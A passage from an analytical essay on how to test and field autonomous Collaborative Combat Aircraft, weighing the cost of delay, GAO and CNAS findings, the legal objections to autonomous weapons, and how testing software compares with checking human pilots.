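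Much of the CSIS evidence concerns cheap drones that attack targets on the ground. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month and can learn from losing them, but the United States can't treat a $30 million jet that way. CSIS also says Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems, but writes elsewhere in the same paper that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone. It recommends experimenting in training and exercises, which would produce more test evidence and doesn't require a lower standard for combat.

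The cost of delay still belongs in the decision. Let q be the chance that another month of testing reveals a serious fault, S the harm avoided by finding it before combat, and D the military cost of waiting a month. More testing is worthwhile if

qS > D.

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the aircraft has a serious fault that appears on average once in 50 flights. If the fault exists, 30 more flights have a 45% chance of exposing it. The overall chance that those flights expose the fault, q, is therefore about 9%. Waiting makes sense if the fault would do at least 11 times as much harm as the delay.

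Nobody can measure D well, because it depends on whether a war breaks out while the aircraft are waiting. In peacetime, the Air Force can greatly reduce D by delivering aircraft to squadrons for training while withholding permission for the riskiest tasks. During a war, when the Air Force is losing crewed aircraft, waiting does far more harm, and officials could reasonably accept weaker evidence.

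### Mature technology and better test tools

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, argues that rushing the start of a programme can slow it down. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) examined a fast route for weapons programmes, which is meant to take no more than five years. Of the 40 programmes that took this route between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technology. Seven of the eight programmes on the route that GAO reviewed in 2026 still had technology that needed more development.

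These figures are good reason to distrust a schedule that assumes an unfinished technology will be ready on time. They don't prove that an early start caused every delay, because programmes with difficult technology would probably take longer on any route. GAO recommends that rapid programmes either start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

The CCA programme partly follows this advice. Its engines, airframes and missiles use fairly familiar technology, and the Air Force is developing the less mature mission software under separate contracts. Software delays therefore don't have to stop production. They could still leave the Air Force with hundreds of jets that fly safely but can't do much of the fighting it bought them for.

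CNAS concentrates on how testers could work faster. It wants contracts to require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that cause new testing problems. Otherwise, testers might treat a learned component as ordinary software and assume it behaves similarly in similar situations. CNAS also recommends test-safety rules that account for having no crew aboard. Testers can reasonably accept more risk with a CCA over an empty desert than with one flying beside a crewed fighter.

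The proposed common, validated simulators would spare each supplier from building its own models of the same enemy aircraft. But if all three CCA suppliers trained their software in the same simulator, all three programs could learn to exploit the same mistake in it. Testers could reduce this risk by testing the programs in a separately built simulator that no supplier had used for training.

### Legal limits

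Some critics doubt that more testing is the right answer. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, proposed that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also proposed banning those that target people and restricting the rest to certain targets, places, times and scales of use. Campaign groups are asking for regulation or a complete ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

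Legally, the person who orders an attack has to distinguish military targets from civilians and judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. The argument is that someone who can't predict what a weapon will attack can't make those judgements properly, however well the weapon performed in its tests.

This is a strong objection to a CCA that chooses its own targets after losing contact with its operator. It is weaker against one that attacks only aircraft that a person has identified from independent information. Air combat also usually takes place where there are fewer civilians than on a battlefield, though there are still some. Human control doesn't always protect them. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

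Legal limits can also make testing easier. Suppose a rule allowed CCA to fire only over the open sea, inside a closed area and at a few known types of aircraft. If these limits fixed five of the twenty factors in the earlier example, the number of starting conditions would fall from 95 trillion to about 30 billion. Testers still couldn't fly them all, but they could concentrate their flights on a much smaller range of situations.

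### The comparison with human pilots

Supporters of faster fielding can fairly point out that no air force tests its pilots exhaustively. A new fighter pilot trains for about two years and passes check flights that cover a small sample of tasks. To rule out an error rate above 5% with 95% confidence, examiners would need to see each pilot fly 59 engagements without an error.

Examiners need far fewer tests for pilots because they already know a lot about people. A pilot who recognises an airliner in sunshine will usually recognise it in light haze, and usually knows when the haze is too thick to tell. Air forces also have decades of records on how pilots who passed similar tests performed later. They have no such record for mission software, and its mistakes can be as hard to anticipate as the small interceptor's chase after a bird or another aircraft.

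Software also differs in that every copy has the same faults. Suppose two fleets of 100 aircraft face the same dangerous situation. In the first, each pilot independently has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake. In the second, every aircraft runs the same program, which has a 1% chance of containing a fault that destroys them all. Both fleets lose one aircraft on average, but the first has about a 0.3% chance of losing five or more, while the second has a 1% chance of losing all 100.

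Real fleets differ less than this. Pilots learn from the same manuals and can make the same mistake, as the crews of three Patriot stations did in 2003. A software fault may also appear only under conditions that few aircraft meet on any given day, although an enemy could try to create those conditions.

Using the same software across a fleet also has advantages. A successful test applies to every aircraft that runs the same version on the same equipment, whereas one pilot's success is weak evidence about another's. Software can fly millions of simulated fights before its first real one, so in these respects an air force could eventually know more about its software than about its pilots. Engineers can also correct a fault once for the whole fleet.

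The comparison with human pilots is a good argument against requiring exhaustive testing, because no pilot could meet that requirement. But before a program is used in combat, it needs many more trials than a pilot's check flight provides, because its examiners know less about it than about a pilot, and because a mistake in approving it could affect hundreds of aircraft.

An air force can limit that damage by updating gradually. If it loads a new version into 50 of its 500 aircraft for the first three months, a new fault can affect only a tenth of the fleet in that period. At 500 flight hours a year each, those 50 aircraft would log about 6,250 hours. If the new version causes no failures in those hours, the air force can rule out a new fault that causes one more than about once in 2,100 hours. The squadrons would have to maintain two versions at once, and pilots would have to know which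 version the aircraft beside them was running.
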